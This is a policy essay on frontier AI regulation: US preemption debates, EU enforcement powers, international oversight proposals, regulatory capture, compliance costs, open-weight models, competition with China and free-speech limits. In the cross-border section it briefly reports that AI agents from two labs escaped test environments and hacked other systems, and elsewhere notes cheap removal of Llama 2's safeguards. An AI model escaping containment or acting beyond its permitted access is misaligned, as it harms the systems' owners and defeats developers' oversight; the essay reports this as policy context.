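A state might still act if a federal regulator does nothing, unless federal law prevents it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping three-year preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

The July FRONTIER bill narrowed the ban. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, so a suit like California's against OpenAI could presumably have gone ahead. The wording left it unclear whether the bill would override existing state laws. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, says the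 bill overrides new state laws, while the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets.

The three leading December proposals give up preemption of stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". There is still a case for one national rule. A lab that has to satisfy several states will spend money on duplicate paperwork, and one large state could in effect set policy for the country, because a lab cannot easily build a separate model for Californians. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) favours "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar safeguards while Washington works towards a national standard.

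Preempting state rules is hard to justify when the federal standard is weak or not yet in force. If a bill preempted them but delayed the federal standard by 18 months, labs could have fewer duties in the meantime than they have now. A fair compromise would replace a state rule only after an equivalent federal rule was in force, much as the states' incident-reporting laws already allow.

Dropping preemption may make a bill harder to pass. Thomas argued in April that people worried about innovation want uniform national rules, people worried about safety want enforceable ones, and neither group can get a law without the other. The December bills offer people worried about innovation much less than the June draft did. Democrats will control Congress from January, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. His administration has spent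 a year opposing state AI laws.

### Across borders

The European Commission has stronger standing powers over frontier models than any American agency. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, restrict the model's sale in Europe, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

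The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation could take a long time. Under another recent law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later.

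Europe's leverage over AI labs comes from its market. If a lab earned $3 billion of its $20 billion revenue there, it would lose far more by leaving than by paying a single $600 million fine. But a ban on European sales would not stop the lab from training, testing or using the same model in California, and the agents that worry the Commission escaped during tests.

Altman's answer to this problem is an international body. In February 2026 he said the world may need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026). He later proposed a forum led by the United States that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), which quotes the proposal from the Financial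 Times. The proposal cites aviation and financial standards as models. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the companies' offer of common standards only if governments and civil society help write them and the standards are enforceable.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, funded mainly by its member states, inspects nuclear sites under agreements with them, but it cannot close a reactor or punish a government. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s but did not uncover the country's secret weapons programme elsewhere until after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then won broader rights of access in countries that agreed to them. In 1992 it found that North Korea had made false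 statements about plutonium, but the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection can therefore detect cheating, and probably deters some of it, but other governments have to punish it.

AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. The IAEA can weigh plutonium and notice when some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could more easily count chips and large data centres. Altman's forum could cut off access to the best American models, and the IAEA largely lacks a comparable tool. Losing access would matter to a country with no frontier lab of its own, but much less to China. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported growing support for Hassabis's plan alongside the arrival of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had startled the industry.

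A country can also enforce its rules on foreign models by regulating the domestic businesses that buy them. Hadfield, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed in 2023 that developers register frontier models with the government, and that businesses face penalties for buying an unregistered one. Employers already have a similar duty to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Software could check a model's registration each time a business used it, so suspending the registration would quickly stop law-abiding businesses from using the model, wherever its developer was based. Criminals would ignore the check, and could keep running any model whose weights were public.

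## How a binding rulebook can go wrong

A power to suspend a model's registration would be useful to the government, and also to any company that wanted a competitor's model suspended. Economists worried about this kind of misuse long before AI labs existed.

### Capture and entrenchment

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. George Stigler described the mechanism in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A favourable rule may be worth millions to each firm in an industry but cost each member of the public only a few dollars, so the firms lobby for it and the public hardly notices.

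American airlines are the usual example of regulation that protects existing companies from competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board set fares for flights between states and decided which airlines could fly. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the business and granted none. Flights within California, which the board did not control, cost roughly half as much as flights of similar length elsewhere. Congress eventually abolished the board but kept the FAA, which regulates safety and does not set fares. An AI safety regulator would be more like the FAA, but if it had the power to approve models, it would also have some control over which companies could compete.

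Rules can entrench big companies even if every official is honest. Suppose auditors and compliance staff cost every developer $50 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.5% of what Alder, the largest of the invented labs, spends on AI each year, but 10% of what the start-up Elm spends. If Elm would otherwise take 1% of Alder's $10 billion in yearly sales, Alder loses less by paying $50 million for a rule that keeps Elm out than by losing $100 million in sales to it.

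Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, favored large technology vendors over small ones for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that in the week after enforcement began in 2018, sites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors. They dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

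Coverage thresholds are the standard remedy. Anthropic praised California's SB 53, when it endorsed the law, for exempting start-ups and smaller companies that are less likely to build powerful models. These exemptions do little for a company like Elm, which is small for the industry but trains a frontier model.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill in which Anthropic proposed letting labs pay their own evaluators. The table compares the draft with the framework Anthropic published in June and with the main House bill.

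| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | July FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate a lab | Evaluators who meet set standards | Anyone who registers and self-certifies | Organisations with a government licence |
| Who can block a model | The government | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review |
| State laws | Narrow override, with doubts resolved in the states' favour | Overrides frontier laws and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

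Under the October draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it showed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the state laws' thresholds for a catastrophe. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so the department would still have had to show that much worse harm was imminent before it could block a model.

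Since nobody would license the evaluators, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or the models, so only Congress could tighten the rules. However, Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER bill on security, failed containment and automated AI research.

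Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the draft translated the June framework for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He said that the thresholds came from California law and that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. He compared the procedure to the emergency court orders available for workplace dangers. He also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That claim is hard to reconcile with a clause that, according to Bot Mutiny, bars every other federal agency and official from suspending a model.

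Mowshowitz answers that a judge can issue a workplace order before the employer has had notice, and that a model capable of catastrophe should be taken down first and argued over later. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company did promise within days to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

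Anthropic's draft seems meant to prevent a repeat of June, when the company lost its two best models to an unexplained government order. That aim is reasonable, but the public also needs protection from Anthropic. The draft's cheap, self-certified audits would hardly trouble a start-up. As evidence of capture, then, the draft suggests that labs will press for weak rules more than for rules that keep newcomers out. Conservatives have a different complaint. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, objects that Amodei keeps asking the government to impose his own proposals on all his competitors.

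Anthropic did not get the text it wanted, and the federal bills from December are much stricter. But the public learned of the draft only through a leak. A lab can also influence a bill without writing it. In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a Senate bill by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Congress could require labs to publish any legislative text they give to lawmakers or regulators.

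Defenders of regulation can reply that without a regulator the labs write all the rules anyway. A captured agency might still be worse than none, since its approval would reassure people who ought to be worried. To detect capture, an observer could compare each final rule with what the big labs requested and what they were already doing. If the agency keeps adopting their requests, its standards never require them to change what they do, and its senior staff keep leaving to work for them, it has probably been captured.

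### What nuclear and drug regulation cost

A regulator can also be too strict. Critics of AI licensing often cite nuclear power, where costs were climbing more than a decade before the Three Mile Island accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes a government study that found plant costs rose by 15% to 20% in the year to March 1968. Labour and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points of this. The rest came from financing, changing interpretations of safety requirements, and money set aside for further changes.

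Researchers still disagree about how much of the later increase was due to regulation. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributed 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, rather than to reactor hardware. It also found that the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation can raise indirect costs too, because inspections and changes ordered halfway through construction require more engineering and supervision. The 72% figure therefore can't settle whether regulation was to blame, though people sometimes quote it as proof that it wasn't. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* puts more of the blame on regulators.

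Comparisons between countries also give mixed evidence on how much regulation adds to the cost of nuclear plants. McMahon's *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West* reports costs of $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt for reactors by Korean and Chinese builders, against more than $8,000 in the West, and quotes a contributor to an MIT study who recommended better construction management. Heikkilä's Finnish thesis, *Regulaatioerojen vaikutukset ydinvoimaloiden rakennuskustannuksiin*, traces a significant part of one Korean design's extra cost to a second containment shell and a structure to catch a melted core, both added to meet European rules. But when she compared a British and a Chinese plant of the same basic design, most of the cost difference came from wages and materials.

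The approval process alone can be expensive. NuScale, an American company, put in two million hours of work and spent about $500 million, as much as Elm spends on AI in a year, to prepare its small reactor for certification. The certification took until 2023.

In return, Americans got reactors that are not known to have killed any member of the public through a radiation accident. But a country that builds fewer reactors burns more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. A regulator that counts only the deaths its own industry might cause will miss these losses. An AI regulator could likewise overlook the harm of blocking a model that would have found a treatment or a flaw in a hospital's software.

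Drug regulation has better data. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs were effective, not just safe. The economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, and blamed the law for most of the drop. Other economists doubted that because drug research was also yielding less in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. If Britain is a fair comparison, American regulation cut the number of new drugs per research dollar roughly in half.

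The regime also prevented harm. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but in at most a few dozen in the United States. After 1962 the agency reviewed some 3,400 older products and judged about a thousand ineffective.

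Speeding up drug reviews seems to have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews introduced in 1992 saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if the extra speed caused every death from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, the loss would be at most about 56,000 years. This is a good argument for paying for enough reviewers, but it is a weak case for abolishing review, because withdrawing a drug stops further harm and withdrawing an AI model may not.

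### What frontier rules might cost a lab

Nobody has measured the cost of complying with a full federal regime for AI labs, because none exists. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used several language models to estimate the work required to comply with a disclosure law, New York's RAISE Act, as then drafted. The estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $560,000, which is trivial for any company that can afford to train a frontier model. The method is crude, but even ten times that amount would be trivial for such a company.

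Waiting for officials to test a model would cost a lab much more than the paperwork. If a new model adds 10% to Alder's $10 billion in yearly sales, a 30-day wait costs about $82 million, and a lab that releases four such models a year loses about $330 million. That is more than six times the $50 million for auditors and compliance staff. Officials could avoid much of this loss by testing the model while the lab prepares its release. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) warns that a patchwork of state rules would add to the cost. This would matter mainly if the states demand different tests and not just different forms.

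A regulator could show whether its reviews were worth the delay by publishing how long each one took and what changed as a result. If it held fifty models for three months each and no developer had to fix anything, either the reviews were useless or labs were fixing problems before applying. Comparing the labs' own test results from before and after the law would help show which.

### Open-weight models

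Spending more on compliance may not help developers who publish their models' weights. A licence usually depends on safeguards, which anyone who downloads the weights can remove. In 2023, researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A regulator that requires safeguards to withstand tampering will therefore reject most of the powerful open models, even if it does not oppose open release.

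Liability for modified versions creates a similar problem. Suppose users make 20,000 versions of an open model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The original developer's expected liability is $200 million, even though it never saw or sold those versions. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions against harm from many modified versions, and its critics predicted that companies would stop publishing weights. During the debate, the bill's sponsors limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, since shutting down other copies would have been impossible.

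The end of open release would be a loss. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone else, a university can study one without a lab's permission, and customers have an alternative if a lab raises its prices. Small developers would suffer most, since many of them build on open models they couldn't afford to train. Some researchers already suspect that the big labs want less of this competition, and that Anthropic's real aim was a ban on Chinese open models when it complained to the US government in 2026 that Alibaba had copied its models' abilities through systematic prompting.

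However, a complete exemption for open-weight models would mean the rules didn't cover the models that nobody can withdraw after release. It would also let a lab that expected to fail a review avoid it by publishing the weights.

A better rule would have testers strip the safeguards first and then measure what the model can do. If the model still could not give much help with a biological weapon, the developer could publish it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues showed in 2025 that building such a model may be achievable. They removed dangerous biological material from a small model's training data, and the model resisted 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge. However, it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Nobody has an equivalent method for hacking, because repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it.

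The regulator would also have to decide whether to block an American model when an equally capable foreign one is already public. Blocking it would prevent little extra harm, but if the regulator always made an exception, the least careful developer in the world would set the American standard. The rule would be doing more harm than good if American companies stopped publishing large models that would have passed the stripped-down test, while downloads of foreign ones kept rising.

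### Whether rules hand the lead to China

At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The fear is that American labs will obey the rules, Chinese labs won't, and China will end up with the most powerful models and the military advantages that come with them.

The size of the American lead depends on how one measures it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He concludes that leads in AI do not last, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains very little in return. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, close to Amodei's figure.

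One weakness in Abiri's argument is that a small lead is also easy to lose. How much of the lead a rule would erase depends largely on whether it delays releases or slows research. If American labs had to wait 30 days before each release, their lead in publicly available models would fall from seven months to six and stay there, because research would continue during the wait. A rule that slowed research by 10% would set the labs back about 1.2 months every year and erase the lead in about six years if China kept its pace. The China objection is therefore weak against rules on testing, security and disclosure, but much stronger against limits on research.

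China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the government first, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Under an official standard, models should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. China's developers caught up quickly while working under what amounts to a licence, which is evidence that requiring approval before release need not cripple an industry. But the rules mainly cover political content and don't apply to research that stays inside a company, so a Chinese lab can comply with all of them and still train a model that is dangerous in the ways American lawmakers fear.

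Cooperation with China would weaken the objection further, and there has been a little. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House had arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. To judge whether American rules caused a shrinking lead, an observer would need to compare when labs in each country finished their models and when they released them. If Chinese labs gained only on release dates, the review process would be the likely cause. If they gained on both, rules on research might be responsible, but so might stolen weights or better access to chips.

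### Rules that outlive their methods

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the draft barely covered general-purpose models. American legislators could easily make a similar mistake. Many of the methods they would be writing rules for do not exist yet, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out in objecting to OpenAI's plan.

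One safeguard is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless Congress renews it. This forces a review, but Congress can let a law lapse without meaning to. The law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats had support in both parties, but it lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget, and it stayed lapsed for six weeks. A sunset clause would also help labs that disliked an AI law, because blocking its renewal is much easier than repealing it.

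Congress could instead let an agency update the rules, but agencies can be slow too. The Government Accountability Office found that federal workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average to develop. Congress would need to set deadlines and allow temporary rules. It would also need to define the agency's powers clearly, because American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024.

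Standards that state a required outcome and leave the method to the company can also fail. In 1991, New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules for houses with general requirements such as keeping water out. Builders adopted cheap new kinds of cladding, inspectors had no detailed standard to check them against, and about 42,000 homes ended up at risk of leaking. Consultants put the cost at NZ$11 billion. The leaks took years to appear, and an AI model's potential to cause a catastrophe might similarly stay hidden until it was too late to prevent one.

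The best arrangement probably combines parts of all three. The statute would name the dangers and give the agency permanent authority, while each technical test would expire after, say, two years unless the agency renewed it. Labs would have to argue against particular tests, because they could not end the whole regime by waiting for it to expire. A test is out of date once labs run it only for the regulator and use something else to make their own decisions. Embedded evaluators could report when that happens.

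### Political misuse and free speech

A government that can block models can use that power against companies it dislikes. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported, and Anthropic sued, accusing the government of violating its constitutional rights. A few months later, the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. It gave different reasons for that order, and nobody has shown that the earlier dispute caused it, but companies shouldn't have to wonder whether such an order is retaliation.

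Neither action relied on a law about frontier models, so leaving AI labs unregulated does not protect them from political pressure. Secret standards make the danger worse. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking the administration to publish its criteria for reviewing models, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. A statute with published criteria and the due-process protections of the July FRONTIER bill would make punishment harder to disguise. But it would also give officials a permanent way to apply that pressure, and a president with a loyal Secretary of Commerce could do a lot of damage before a court intervened.

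The free-speech objection applies even if the regulator is honest. A model's weights are information, and its output is mostly text. Requiring official permission to publish either looks like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts almost never allow. Federal appeals courts have held since about 2000 that computer code can be protected speech.

The best reply is that code also makes computers do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against publishing it because the order was aimed at what the program did. A rule that blocks a model because it can hack into power stations could survive on the same reasoning, although no court has ruled on a licence for AI models. Whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech is also unsettled. In 2025, a federal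 judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

Some duties are more open to legal challenge than others. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation, because the reports forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish the results of testing whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons seems much easier to defend. A rule against large-scale manipulation, one of the five risks in ARI's blueprint, would be harder to defend, because officials would have to decide which persuasive messages were manipulative.

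Some governments already set political requirements for AI. China's rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what the order called ideological bias, and the order gave diversity policies as an example. It covered only government purchases, but a licensing agency could apply a similar preference to every model sold in the country.

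Congress can reduce the risk by letting the regulator block models only for a short list of physical and digital dangers, and by forbidding it to consider a model's opinions. The regulator should also publish each company's test results and waiting times as far as security allows. Reporters and judges could then ask why, for example, a model from a company that had criticised the president waited three times as long as another model with similar scores.
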